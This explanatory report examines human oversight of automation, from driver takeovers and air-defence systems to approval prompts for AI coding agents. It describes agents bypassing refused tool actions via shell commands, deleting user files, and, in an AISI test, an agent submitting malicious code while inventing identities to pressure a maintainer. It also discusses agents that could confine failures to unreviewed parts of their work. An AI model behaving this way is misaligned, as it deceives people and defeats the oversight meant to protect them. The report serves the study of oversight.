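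The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had removed the second employee from each car, and it rarely checked the video it had of its operators at work. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. After so many uneventful trips, Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching the road.

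After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also made the Volvo's emergency braking available and allowed its own software to brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. The braking changes are probably more dependable, because they work even if nobody is watching the road.

### Why watching is a poor preparation for taking over

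In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied why people struggle to take over when automation fails. They attribute the problem to lost skills and lost situation awareness. Operators lose awareness because they become complacent or less vigilant, get different feedback from the system, and shift from processing information actively to receiving it passively.

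To test this, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then had the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people kept while using the program strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely cause of this loss.

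If they are right, keeping an operator's eyes on the road is only part of the solution. Someone who watches a car steer itself may see everything and still understand the traffic less well than someone who has to use what they see. Researchers have proposed sharing tasks between person and machine to keep the person involved. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores this idea in a control task. But a car that steers and controls its own speed leaves the driver with the passive work of watching.

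The navigation experiment supports the idea that being out of the loop slows people down, but it does not establish how many seconds a driver needs to take over. The Tempe records contain two response times for the same operator. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. At 44 mph, a car travels nearly 200 feet in that time. In the crash, she began to steer about one second after looking up and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up.

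These measurements describe one trained person and should not be used as a standard, but they illustrate why it is not enough to measure the time until a driver first touches the controls. In the crash, the driver touched them after only about a second, but she had not yet slowed the car or steered it clear. A designer should also measure how long drivers take to respond correctly and how well they drive in the following seconds. Test takeovers should come without notice after a long uneventful drive, because participants who are waiting for a failure will notice it sooner.

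### Training, interface and organisation

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's Autopilot to examine what happens when users get almost no training. Drivers often learn what such systems can do by using them or by reading notes that come with a software update, and no exam checks what they have understood. The paper cites research linking confidence in these systems to distraction, ignored warnings and slower reactions in emergencies.

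In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. It concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

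Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software. The update made alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switched on the steering function, and suspended it for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update included no training, and drivers could ignore some of its safety features. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into the update.

Kahn and colleagues recommend setting standards for what users must understand. This would help drivers who overestimate what the car can do, but knowledge is not enough. The Uber operator had completed a three-week training programme. Tesla's president wrote that he missed his exits while reading emails, and added that he knew this was "not a recommended use".

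Interfaces matter even when operators are highly trained. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that block manoeuvres that could damage the aircraft or lead to a loss of control. Boeing aircraft warn the pilot at such limits but let the pilot override them. Kahn and colleagues think either approach can be safe if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. Boeing departed from this with MCAS, an automatic function that many 737 MAX pilots had never heard of. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus, the pilots faced so many alerts at once that the stall was very hard to recognise. In both cases, the interface left the pilots with less time to decide and act.

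Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, to show what difference an organisation makes. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can fire without human input, and have similar modes of operation. In automatic mode, the operator is on standby and can halt an attack but does not have to approve it. In semi-automatic mode, the system picks out the threats and the operator acts as an approver, deciding whether to fire.

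The Army made automatic mode the Patriot's default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics described the Army's training as rote drills that gave soldiers little practice in judgment. The Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, and operators became used to "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and operators had a formal right to refuse, but the Army had trained them to agree quickly, and they confirmed attacks on wrongly identified targets.

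The Navy preferred human decisions, so several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had received warnings of a possible attack.

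These cases are too few and too different to establish which policy is safer. Part of the evidence for the Navy's sceptical approach is a 1991 training manual, so it is also uncertain how much scepticism the Vincennes crew had learned three years earlier. But the comparison undermines the idea that giving people more authority is enough. The Patriot operators needed to question a wrong identification, while the Vincennes crew needed to accept a correct one, and neither had much time to work out whether the identification was right.

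### What alerts and driver monitoring can fix

Carmakers can point to cameras in modern cars that track the driver's eyes and trigger an alert if they leave the road for too long. These alerts can cut short a long look away, but they don't ensure that the driver can take over in time. The Uber operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, and an alert after five seconds would have interrupted it. Her last look down, however, began six seconds before impact, so the same alert would have sounded about one second before the crash, just as she looked up anyway.

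NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is the latest official study of the problem. It investigates two crashes from early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on certain highways. BlueCruise alerts drivers when they have looked away for five continuous seconds. If they do not look back, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes.

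In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at almost 75 mph hit a stationary car and killed that car's driver. The Ford had alerted its own driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact. If he braked as hard as the Tempe calculation assumes, he had about six seconds after the second alert to respond. Traffic ahead may have hidden the stationary car for part of that time, but the NTSB found that the Ford driver had adequate opportunity to avoid it.

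The driver kept looking back at the car's central screen, where he was probably using the navigation. In the last five seconds he looked at the road three times, for one second in total and never for longer than 0.4 seconds. Those glances were too short for him to recognise the danger, but each one reset the timer because BlueCruise counted a glance of 0.2 seconds or more as looking at the road.

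The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The Ford was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and its driver was impaired by alcohol. The monitor recorded her as looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds, although she was probably using her phone. Investigators put a stand-in driver in a similar car and had him look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as on the road every time.

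Carmakers can fix some of this. The NTSB wants Ford to detect many short distractions that add up, and to tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, cars must already detect repeated glances away from the road. According to Shepardson of Reuters, Ford said it would take the NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration", and NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations under way.

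Even a perfect eye tracker could not show whether the driver has understood the scene. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional mind-wandering, in which the eyes may stay on the road. Ford's monitor also does not detect drowsiness or intoxication.

The machine can warn the operator of a hazard only if it detects the hazard. The San Antonio car had its automatic emergency braking switched on, but the system never triggered braking because it had not detected anything ahead. According to the NTSB, a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed in the dark was probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision-avoidance systems at the time. An alert would have been most valuable in that situation, but the car had no basis for giving one. Similarly, for most of the last six seconds before the Tempe crash, the software's prediction was wrong and it had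 no basis for treating the situation as an emergency.

A designer can compensate by limiting where and how fast the machine operates. If the Philadelphia car had been going the posted 45 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact, and braking would have taken less of the available time. The NTSB wants Ford to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is active, because drivers could switch it off and still drive hands-free. It also wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle.

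### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people to help the cars remotely. When Waymo's software is uncertain about a situation, it sends a question to a remote agent and can use or reject the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the agents do not watch the cars continuously. Judged by what happens if they do nothing, the agents are closer to approvers than to standby operators, because a stopped car waits if it gets no answer.

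This arrangement allows each person to cover many cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly 43 cars per agent if the whole fleet was on the road. No standby driver could supervise 43 moving cars. The arrangement works only if the cars rarely need help at the same time, and Waymo has not disclosed how often agents receive requests for help. Neither have the six other companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

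A power cut tested this assumption in December 2025 by disabling traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent that this is safe. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while waiting for answers, and Waymo eventually paused the service.

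An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle 140 requests a minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each ask once an hour sends only 50 a minute on average. But if 300 cars ask within the same minute, the last one waits for about two minutes, even if no more requests arrive. A planner who knew only the average rate would conclude that there were plenty of agents.

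Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving cars in a particular order. That is difficult if agents treat each car as a separate case. Waymo's solution was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces the agents' workload but also removes some human checks.

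Remote agents can also give wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan, who answered no. The car then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Several human drivers also passed it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, records no crash.

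The car was in a safe position until the agent answered, so this resembles a wrong override more than a missed machine error. All seven companies assured the senator's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and this case casts doubt on that assurance. Software can reject an instruction to drive into a wall that its sensors detect, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

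Stopping can also be dangerous or disruptive. A stationary car can block an ambulance, and on a fast road the next driver may not notice it. Still, an agent advising a car stopped in a suitable place usually has time to examine the images and ask a colleague. Someone who takes over a moving car has to react as quickly as a driver inside it, despite a narrower view and a delayed connection.

Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds in each direction for agents in the US and 250 for those abroad. The round trip for an agent abroad is therefore half a second, which hardly matters when the agent is answering a question about a parked car. But a car at 44 mph travels 32 feet in that time, and if a remote driver needed to react within the 1.4 seconds in the earlier table, the delay would use up more than a third of them. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds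 can make remote driving dangerous. Some companies' worst-case delays exceeded that, though the report found no comparable limit for remote advice.

Waymo told Congress that it had never used remote staff to move its taxis on US roads, although they could move a stopped car in rare circumstances, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla does allow remote driving, at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels about seven feet in half a second and can stop within a few more feet, so there is much more room for delay than at higher speeds. Collisions can still happen. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla reported a crash to NHTSA that was classified as a remote operator collision. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how risky the practice is without knowing how often its staff drive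 remotely.

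## Reviewing and approving the actions of AI agents

Approvers usually have more time than standby drivers, but the number of questions can wear them down. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. A single task, such as reorganising a program's login code, can trigger dozens of prompts.

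### What the agent asks and what the user sees

A coding agent has built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. It can also run shell commands, which are lines of text that can start any program on the computer. The software around the AI model decides which of these actions need the user's consent. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* and found that the default consent settings differ widely.

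| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses |

These settings apply only to the built-in tools. For shell commands, most of the agents check the command's text against a list of patterns, then run it, refuse it or ask the user. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, has since replaced most prompts on many of its plans with an automatic check.

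The approval prompt usually shows the command, and the user has to work out what it will do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user told Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt showed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it for the old and new words. A programmer could probably follow that in about ten seconds. But a prompt to run a file called setup.py looks routine and doesn't show what is in the file.

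The user can typically allow the command once, allow it for the rest of the session, always allow commands of that kind, or refuse. The Codex prompt included an option to skip future approvals for "sed -i", a command that edits files in place, so a user who only wanted one word changed could have let later edits through without review. Wang and colleagues point out that such permissions keep growing because no mechanism narrows them again.

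Many users give agents broad permission to act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

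Refusing a command stops only that command, and the agent may reach the same result another way. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, shell commands offered a way around the limits on built-in tools. For example, an agent that is not allowed to open a file with its reading tool can print the contents with a shell command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tools let users specify whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

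### Approving an action and reviewing finished work

Programmers also review the code an agent has written, usually before it joins the main version of the software. The reviewer is an approver too, since the new code waits for a decision. But a code reviewer can see the whole change, test it, and usually undo it later. A permission prompt shows only a single step, which may be irreversible, and it often appears while the user is busy with something else.

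The two checks also catch different harms. A command that wipes a database or sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review would miss it.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

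Anthropic's usage data suggest that how an agent asks for approval also matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. The comparison is loose, since people often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently. Still, these users are clearly willing to refuse when they can see what the agent intends to do.

### What it costs to read every prompt

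Suppose a company has 20 developers who each get 200 prompts a day. If they spend 10 seconds reading each prompt, that takes each developer about 33 minutes a day and the whole team about 11 hours. If one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, the team's 4,000 daily prompts include 0.8 harmful ones on average, and each developer sees one about every 25 working days.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people approve actions without thinking. In the invented company, a perfect approver would accept 99.98% of prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% and takes this as a sign that many click without thinking. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. As with the review logs that Kasneci and Kasneci describe, someone has to plant an error to learn whether people are reading.

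Anthropic tested how well people review an AI agent's actions by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

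Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts, and the testers had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own files. Habituation would produce a fall like the one from 17% to 5%. But if the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the fastest clickers, differences between testers explain part of the fall. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% on commands chosen to look dangerous is very low.

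If the invented company's developers catch 13.6% of harmful commands, they stop about one every nine working days and approve about six in the same period. Each catch takes roughly 100 hours of reading. If they also refuse 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code users do, they turn down about 1,100 harmless commands for every harmful one. Some of those refusals are useful because a harmless command can still be wrong for the task, and the rest may waste only half a minute each. As in the earlier break-even calculation, whether the prompts are worth the time depends on how much harm each caught command would have done.

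### How code reviewers change with experience

The best evidence on how approvers change over months comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these changes, and sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

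| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviewer requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the remaining reviews, the reviewer commented without deciding either way. Of the reviewers, 52% approved a larger share in the second half of their reviews than in the first, and 28% approved a smaller share.

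Yu and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the rise in approval of agents' changes. In the same projects, approval of changes written by humans fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The median size of agents' changes hardly moved, so the rise is unlikely to have come from smaller changes that were easier to check. To test whether the agents had improved over the year, the researchers estimated for each reviewer whether approval depended more on the date or on the number of reviews already done. The number of reviews was the better predictor.

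That last test is weaker than it sounds, because each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is little data for separating the two effects. The study also does not measure code quality directly, and all four of the agents it compares were updated during the year, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' work.

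Yu and colleagues think habituation better explains the decline in comments, because a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers who inspect just as closely would also have less to comment on if the code had improved. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that the changes spent longer in a queue, so this figure doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

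The study gives good evidence that reviewers approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience, and weaker evidence that they look less carefully. It cannot show how much bad code they approved. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the approved changes and count the defects, or plant defects and count how many the reviewers missed.

### When an approval fails to protect files

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents that misused their access to files. Of these, 158 described actual damage or leaks, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled the causes with the help of an AI agent, whose work they checked, and could assign several causes to one report.

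Failures of user review contributed to 105 reports. The most common failure, in 80 reports, was that the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt and so did not review them first. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative (six reports involved both failures). Some users had switched off the prompts because they faced hundreds of them in a session.

One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" normally stands for that directory in a shell command. Even if a prompt had shown the full command, a hurried user might have approved it.

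Users often cannot rely on the agent to notice the mistake. In 68% of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had happened. Most users noticed quickly, but often too late to undo the damage, 40% of which was permanent where the outcome was known.

These reports cannot show what share of harmful commands users catch, because people seldom post about an approval prompt that worked, so the number of harmful commands that users rejected is unknown. In the reports, the model and the software around it failed more often than users did. The model contributed to 168 reports, usually by doing something the user had not intended, and the software contributed to 218. Zhong and colleagues conclude that users need to see a command's effects on their files and be able to undo them. Users would then review many actions afterward instead of approving them beforehand.

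### How developers decide what to approve

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Their decisions about whether to approve an agent's request depended on how risky and far-reaching the action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than allowing destructive commands or the use of sensitive data. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they reviewed requests.

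Wu and colleagues found a similar but weak gradient. In their study, 21% of developers often approved, without close review, requests to read secrets or other sensitive files, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet and outside services. The 21% figure is still high, given that these requests could expose a password.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were no more careful with them. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other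 developers did. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample is not representative, so these differences may not hold elsewhere. Still, they make it doubtful that warning developers about the risks would be enough.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to examine the remaining requests less closely. A company that removes routine prompts hoping its staff will concentrate on the important ones should check whether they do.

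Supervision itself is also tiring. Half of the respondents said that agents had reduced their workload but also that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps approving the same request may be worn out, so a tool that learns from past approvals could treat fatigue as a preference.

Users can write rules in advance, while they are fresh, but such rules did badly in an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The users' rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either one-by-one approval or an automated reviewer did. One-by-one approval did not work well either, since a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

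### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents, as companies now design them, gradually weaken the human oversight they depend on, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Their argument begins with the developer's two jobs, finishing a task and judging whether each step is safe. Judging safety means keeping track of the agent's plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong next. The agent produces output faster than anyone can read it, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they also lose practice at the work itself, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

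Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour agents that write confident summaries and present simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier. This feedback loop can arise without anyone intending it whenever a company wants correct, well-examined actions but measures approval instead. An agent that could predict which parts of its work its user won't inspect might even confine its failures to those parts.

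Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which demands much more attention. They think better explanations and logs would help, but warn that a tired user may not read them and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. They also doubt that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training AI on users' preferences would reproduce the preferences of worn-out users.

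Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Anthropic's experiment fits the claim that attention fades within a session. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and cite related findings, such as people's preference for models that flatter them, but they cite no study that traces the whole loop in a working agent. They also group fatigue with lost skill, although fatigue should pass after a break and lost skill takes practice to rebuild. The developers who reject 39% of plans have evidently not lost the ability to judge an agent's work, so for now poor prompts and fatigue seem to be the larger part of the problem.

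A more optimistic view is that experienced users supervise better by approving fewer individual steps, letting the agent work and interrupting when it goes wrong. Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 offer some support for this. According to Blockchain News, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent was also higher among the experienced users, at about 9% compared with about 5% for new users.

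Users who do this become standby operators, who have difficulty staying alert and stepping in on time. Interrupting works well if an agent is spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but not if it deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers cited a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

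The data also do not show that the interruptions are effective. The Decoder interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users grant agents more freedom without intervening much more often. An agent that works longer between prompts may give its user more to correct in each turn, and people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from beginners in other ways. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's article as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the setting to suit themselves rather than from growing trust. To show that interrupting works better, a study would have to compare how many harmful actions each group stops before they take effect.

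### A reviewer who refused harmful code

A human check stopped an AI agent in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI was measuring how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

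In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused real-world harm.

The maintainer succeeded against an agent that was trying to deceive, which is harder than spotting an honest mistake. But the maintainer was also much better placed than a developer answering permission prompts, having been given a finished change from a stranger to examine, not having set the agent its task, and gaining nothing by letting it continue. The case therefore supports independent code review more than it supports permission prompts, though a single refusal can't show how often even code reviewers catch such changes.

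AISI credits human judgment and good security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but it does not recommend relying on them. It writes that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Nobody at AISI was approving the agents' actions or watching them live, and its security team discovered the activity through unusual network traffic. AISI is now restricting what agents can reach on the internet during these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

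## Choosing the operator's role, or whether to have one

After the July incident, AISI chose to rely more on technical barriers and less on someone noticing in time. Other designers face a similar choice when they decide how much a machine should do by itself. The table lists the main options, starting with the one that gives the machine the least independence.

| Arrangement | How it works | Figures that favour it |
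|---|---|---|
| No AI | A person does the whole job | The machine fails often and operators catch few of its errors |
| AI as second reader | The person decides first, the AI gives a separate opinion, and someone resolves disagreements | Both make errors, but seldom on the same cases, and there is time for a second look |
| AI advice on every case | The person decides with the advice in view | High catch rate, low wrong-override rate |
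| Human approval | The machine proposes an action, which waits for consent | A wrong action does far more harm than a delay, the catch rate is high, and each person gets few requests |
| Uncertain cases sent to a person | The machine handles the other cases alone | Most of the machine's errors are in cases it marks as uncertain, and people do better on those cases |
| Standby monitoring | The machine acts, and the person takes over when it fails | Failures are easy to notice, and there is much more time than a takeover needs |
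| Full automation | Nobody intervenes in individual cases | The machine fails so rarely that an operator would spoil more answers than they fixed, or there is no time to intervene |

A designer seldom has all of these figures, but one of them can be enough to rule out several options. If drivers have only 1.4 seconds to respond, standby monitoring is a poor choice however attentive they are. A catch rate near zero rules out any design that relies on the operator to correct the machine. The designer must then use the machine's failure rate to choose between a machine working alone and no machine at all.

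### Stages and levels of automation

The options in the table treat the job as a single task, but a designer can also automate parts of it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard division into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might then deliver the drug.

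Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the selection stage, for example, a machine might offer several options, suggest one, act unless the person vetoes it, or act without allowing a veto. A hospital could automate a diagnosis completely and still leave the treatment to a doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues would choose the levels by considering first their effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, and then the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do.

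Companies still use schemes of this kind. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts AI agents into four "scopes", summarised in Huang's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. The scopes range from agents that can only read data, through agents that need approval for every action, to agents that start their own work under strategic human oversight.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out how more automation affects performance. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher level or a later stage counted as more automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and the result, and then averaged these correlations.

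| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation helped with routine work but made people worse at taking over when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. The finding favours letting a machine gather and analyse information while a person chooses what to do, at least where a failure would be very serious. Where failures are rare and mild, the better routine performance may matter more.

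The result for breakdowns comes from only nine of the experiments. Five found that people did worse with more automation, two found no difference and two found that they did better. In all nine, the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. These experiments are therefore more informative about standby operators than about a radiologist whose software keeps running and misses a tumour.

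An experiment with simulated weapons control also supports leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with this arrangement than under full automation. The FAA's design standard similarly requires that users have meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because they cannot stay aware of a system's state passively.

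Some researchers doubt that such findings carry over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. A designer can use the stages to generate options, but should not expect them to predict how well a particular plant or hospital will perform.

### When the pair does worse than one of its members

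Many designers have the AI advise the operator on every case because they expect a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone. The largest test of this expectation is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

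On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is small by the usual conventions. The gain over people alone was larger, at 0.64 standard deviations, but there were signs that journals had favoured studies that found such gains.

Results varied widely around the average, and the most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, and two of those tasks show one pattern each.

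| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people must have introduced more errors than they corrected. If they corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 reviews, for instance, they also changed 13 of its 73 right answers to wrong ones. In the bird task, people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

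The kind of task mattered too. The pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 results came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most safety-critical decisions, such as whether to call a patient back, are choices from a fixed set of options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

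These results do not justify removing every operator who is less accurate than the machine. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors may be worth keeping even if average performance falls. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

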